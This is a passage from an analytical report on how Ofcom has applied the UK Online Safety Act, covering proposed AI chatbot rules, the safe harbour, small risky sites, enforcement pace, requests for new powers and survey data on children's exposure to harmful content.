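Critics objected both to the rules and to how ministers would make them. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex who advises the Online Safety Act Network, said the change amounted to adding "a third of the Online Safety Act". According to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, Parliament could accept or reject the new rules but not amend them. That is a serious objection because section 216A leaves the hard questions to ministers, such as which chatbots to exempt and what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

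In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at the firm, said that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he already considered too prescriptive. His point also bears on Dawes's claim that technology neutrality is one of the Act's strengths. Section 216A defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. A shop with an AI assistant on its website would qualify unless ministers exempted it. But the power is tied to illegal content and crime, so it is closer to regulating particular uses of AI than to regulating the whole technology, which Dawes warned would be like regulating electricity.

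Section 216A by itself places no duties on any chatbot. Ministers must first draft regulations, and both Houses must approve them. If ministers do not put a draft before Parliament by the end of 2026, section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires them to report on their progress by 31 December.

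## Whether the gaps lie in the law or in Ofcom's use of it

When MPs or peers point to a gap in online protection, Dawes usually answers that Parliament set the limits and Ofcom has to apply the law as written. She gave the same answer to explain why the codes don't cover misinformation. Her critics say Ofcom reads its powers too narrowly and uses them too slowly.

The harshest criticism came from the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing harmful material online. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 20 May 2025, Onwurah read out the charity's view that nobody could credibly call Ofcom's implementation of the Act "anything other than a disaster". Dawes said she had great respect for Molly's father, Ian Russell, but disagreed. She said the new codes for children were a huge change in industry practice.

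Some of the people who shaped the Act also blame Ofcom. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government set out its first plans for the law, told the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Woods, the Essex law professor, had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but said its codes concentrated on things the Act specifically mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages. Both witnesses helped to design the system, so they have a stake in the answer, and Wright admitted he was not impartial.

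Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, said Ofcom had told the peers in writing that platforms have no duty to look for illegal content proactively, although section 10 of the Act requires them to prevent access to it. The text partly supports him, because a platform can hardly prevent people from seeing a post if it waits for someone to complain. But section 10 requires only proportionate measures, and it does not require companies to scan everything their users post.

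### Safe harbour

Onwurah objected that the safe harbour lets companies ignore whatever the codes leave out. She told Dawes that if Ofcom has written no measure for a problem, "basically they do not need to do anything".

Dawes replied that companies have to assess their risks first. She said that if an assessment revealed a risk that no measure addressed, Ofcom would ask the company what it would do about it, and the company could not leave the risk alone. Onwurah pointed out that the company had to identify the risk in the first place. Dawes said Ofcom could find risks that companies had missed, and would add measures to the codes as it learned more.

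The disagreement matters in areas such as livestreaming, whose dangers to children Dawes listed in May 2025 among the subjects that still needed new measures. If a video app had found that adults were using its livestreams to groom children, then on Onwurah's reading it could have adopted every measure in the existing codes and counted as compliant while the grooming went on. On Dawes's reading, Ofcom would have pressed the app to find its own remedy. The wording of section 49 favours Onwurah's reading, because it treats a company that takes the recommended measures as complying with the duty. Ofcom could have asked the app for a remedy but might have struggled to compel one.

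Dawes came close to accepting this before the Communications and Digital Committee on 14 October 2025. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, told her that critics thought the codes rewarded companies for following processes even when the outcomes were bad. She replied that Parliament had chosen the safe harbour and had required the measures to be clear and detailed. Where the codes failed to address an evident risk, she said, "it is on us to try to come up with new measures". In May she had put that burden on the company. In October she also said that some risks would remain, for example in private messaging, where Parliament had limited what Ofcom could require.

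Parliament is responsible for the safe harbour, but Ofcom decides what goes into the codes and when. By October, Ofcom had considered banning under-18s from livestreaming but had instead proposed switching off comments, likes, payments and screen capture on their streams. Dawes had told MPs that Ofcom could not get this package into the first codes "for whatever reason", without saying that the Act had prevented it.

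### Small but risky sites

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, had sat on the committee that considered which services should be categorised and so have extra duties. He told Dawes he was perplexed that Ofcom had advised the government to leave out small but harmful sites. After a hard fight, Parliament had amended the bill so that the strictest categories could include such sites.

Dawes said Ofcom did not believe it had that discretion. She had gone through the passage line by line with Ofcom's lawyers the week before and thought it was fundamentally about reach, meaning how many people see a service's content. In her view, adding risky sites with little reach would not fit that part of the Act.

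Both of them can cite the text in support. The amendment allows a site's functions to put it in the top category even if it has few users. But schedule 11 of the Act also requires ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service. It does not require them to consider how harmful the content is, though it lets them add other factors they think relevant. Ofcom's reading was therefore reasonable but not the only one possible, and it left the amendment with little practical effect.

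Dawes's stronger argument was practical. The extra duties, such as publishing transparency reports, would do little about a forum that exists to encourage suicide. The strictest measures in the codes already apply to risky small sites. Ofcom had recently opened investigations into four such services: a suicide forum, two pornography sites and a nudify app.

This works only if small sites obey Ofcom or Ofcom can force them to, and results have been mixed. By October 2025 some small file-sharing services had installed hash-matching after Ofcom took enforcement action, and other sites had blocked British visitors. But when Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, the site's lawyer reportedly said it would pay "when pigs fly". A year later, most of the providers Ofcom had fined still had not paid.

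### Openness

The argument over Ofcom's meetings with technology companies has less to do with the law. When Dawes refused to name the companies, she cited commercial confidentiality and the practice of other regulators, but no provision of the Act. She offered a regular bulletin with the number of companies Ofcom was supervising.

Onwurah suggested a compromise in which Ofcom would publish how many hours it spent with companies earning more than £100 million and how many with smaller ones. She said her constituents already thought big tech was in league with the government. Dawes agreed to look at how Ofcom could improve, but did not expect to change her mind about naming companies. Dawes's colleague Black defended the policy with the example of telecoms companies that report live cyber-attacks to Ofcom and might stop doing so if it publicised them. The example supports secrecy about what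 companies disclose, but does not explain why Ofcom should conceal the fact that it meets Meta or TikTok, which would surprise nobody. Dawes's softer position in January 2026 suggests that Ofcom had more choice than she had implied.

Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, made a more serious complaint to the Communications and Digital Committee on 1 September 2026, saying that Ofcom had refused to show her the platforms' risk assessments. She said that when she threatened to use her statutory powers to obtain them, Ofcom told her it would try to stop her. This matters for the safe harbour because Dawes's defence of it depends on companies assessing their risks honestly. Dawes said that some big companies had at first rated their risks far too low, and outsiders cannot check whether the revised assessments are better.

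### Pace and caution

In October 2025 Baroness Owen put to Dawes another of the Molly Rose Foundation's criticisms, that Ofcom's gradualist approach was "slow and reactive". Dawes denied that the approach was gradual. She said the protections against grooming were a big change even for the largest platforms, and that Ofcom had always described its first codes as a starting point. She said Ofcom would enforce those codes while adding further measures, some of which the foundation had suggested.

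Baroness Fleet, a Conservative peer, then raised the criticism that Ofcom was too slow and lacked the people and skills it needed. Dawes replied, "Nothing is fast enough." She said the children's codes had come into force in late July, and that Ofcom had demanded risk assessments from the big companies by early August and given them until 30 September to explain how they were carrying out the measures.

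That is a quick timetable, and much of the earlier delay came from the 18 months Parliament allowed for writing the main codes. But that does not explain why Ofcom had still not decided the X case nine months after opening it. In a notice issued before Ofcom's executives gave evidence in September 2026, the Communications and Digital Committee repeated the criticism that Ofcom's approach was slow and reactive.

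Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October 2026 that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, one of two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X, and that Meta had sued Ofcom three times. He said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles" on key legal cases. He knew that people saw Ofcom as slow or legalistic, and attributed this largely to poor communication but ultimately to performance. Some caution makes sense, because a defeat in court could narrow the Act for every later case.

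Dawes had sounded bolder in January. Hersey reported that she told peers Ofcom was "very open" to risk in enforcement because it was working in a new area. She also said Ofcom had no obligation to consider how its decisions might affect trade deals with the United States. De Souza had sensed "almost a pulling back" after the American government changed, but said she did not know whether this had happened. She wanted some big fines, but also blamed ministers for failing to give Ofcom political cover.

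In her letter challenging the accuracy of Dawes's October evidence on GB News, Dinenage also disputed Dawes's description of Ofcom's response as "pretty quick". She did so because the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had learned from Dawes's written reply that Ofcom had misidentified the programme a complaint was about and had taken over four months to open an investigation.

### Asking for new powers

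Ofcom is well placed to identify gaps in the law, and in October 2025 Dawes promised peers that it would tell the government about them. Knight asked whether Ofcom would publish its recommendations, and suggested artificial intelligence, relationship apps and virtual private networks (VPNs), which can help people avoid age checks by making them appear to be in another country, as possible subjects. Dawes was "quite reluctant", saying that changing the law was a matter for the government and Parliament and that she did not want talk of future legislation to distract companies from their existing duties.

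The worry about distraction is reasonable, and Woods later made a similar point about replacing the Act entirely. But publishing the advice would still have left the decisions to Parliament. Keeping it private made it harder for MPs to tell whether Ofcom lacked a power or had chosen not to use one, and one result was the long confusion over standalone chatbots.

A year later Ofcom was more forthcoming. At the request of peers, Griffiths sent their committee a list of possible changes to consider in the court orders that can cut off a site's income or block it in the UK. Two weeks later, Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom might ask for more powers.

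The main proposal concerned sites that comply just long enough to avoid a court order. If a suicide forum blocks British visitors the day before Ofcom plans to go to court, for example, Ofcom can no longer show a continuing breach and so cannot start the process, even though the owner could lift the block a month later. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek an order in advance against a site that could easily return. He also wanted courts to be able to make orders when a company's only failing was an unpaid fine, and to make orders that could extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing.

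Another concern was that, even in urgent cases, Ofcom currently has to show that a company is probably breaking the rules to get an interim order, which takes almost as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggested that grounds to suspect a breach should be enough when the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm. He also raised the possibility of giving Ofcom a new power to order temporary action itself, with safeguards. This would be the fastest remedy but also the most open to challenge, because Ofcom could restrict a service before a court had considered the case.

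These proposals are good evidence that the law limits what Ofcom can do about evasive sites overseas. They do not address Wright's and Collins's complaint about what Ofcom asks of large platforms under its existing powers.

### Whether children are seeing less harmful content

Dawes told MPs in May 2025 that the proof of Ofcom's work would be changes in companies' systems and, ultimately, people reporting less harm. By October she could point to some changes in systems. Pornography sites had introduced age checks, as had X, Discord, Reddit and Bluesky. Some social media companies had altered the algorithms that choose what young people see, and privacy settings had begun to change to protect children from grooming. She said Meta had introduced special accounts for teenagers in response to regulation, including the European Union's, so that change cannot be credited to the Act alone.

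MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026) reported over 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. But Ofcom warned that systems that guess a user's age from their behaviour might be missing many children.

The evidence on what children see is less encouraging. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences*, published in May 2026, compared two surveys of secondary school pupils aged 11 to 17. Ofcom questioned 1,396 pupils in March and April 2025, before the children's duties took effect, and 1,625 in November and December, about four months after. It asked them which types of harmful content, from a list, they had come across online in the past four weeks.

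| What 11- to 17-year-olds reported | Before the duties | After the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| Pornography, or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Inappropriate content that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |
| Always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age | 81% | 74% |

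With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the rise from 70% to 73% does not show that things got worse. The surveys could also have missed a small improvement. Ofcom treated the increase in bullying as significant. It thought the fall in upsetting content might reflect a decline in the worst material, but warned that children may not accurately remember what they saw or how they felt.

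The broadest figure counts a child who saw one spiteful comment in a game the same as a child who saw dozens of violent videos. The figure for content about pornography, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders matters more under the Act, because platforms are supposed to prevent children from seeing this material at all. That figure barely moved. Among children who had seen such content, the share who named TikTok as a source rose from 35% to 42%, while the shares naming YouTube and Facebook fell.

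Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), its first statutory review of the subject, in the same week as Dawes's October hearing. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content over the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. It recommended adding content that stigmatises people's bodies or glamorises depression to the Act's list of priority content for children, so it was publicly proposing a change to the law in at least this area.

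The headline of William (2026), *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, overstates the survey's finding. Nobody knows what children would have seen without the Act, and the survey does not measure everything the Act is meant to prevent. Dawes, for instance, has said Ofcom's pressure on platforms brought improvements "particularly against grooming", according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. A survey about harmful content would not detect a fall in approaches from strangers. Wright suggested exposure might have stayed level because new harms were multiplying as fast as the Act dealt with old ones. That is possible, but he offered no figures to support it.

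The surveys also can't show whether the law or Ofcom is at fault. If children still see as much harmful content, either the codes are too weak or platforms have not properly adopted the measures in them, in which case Ofcom needs to enforce them harder. Ofcom has asked Meta, TikTok and YouTube for more detail on how they detect harmful content and keep it from children. STV News reported that Ofcom had promised enforcement action, possibly including fines, if their systems fell short.
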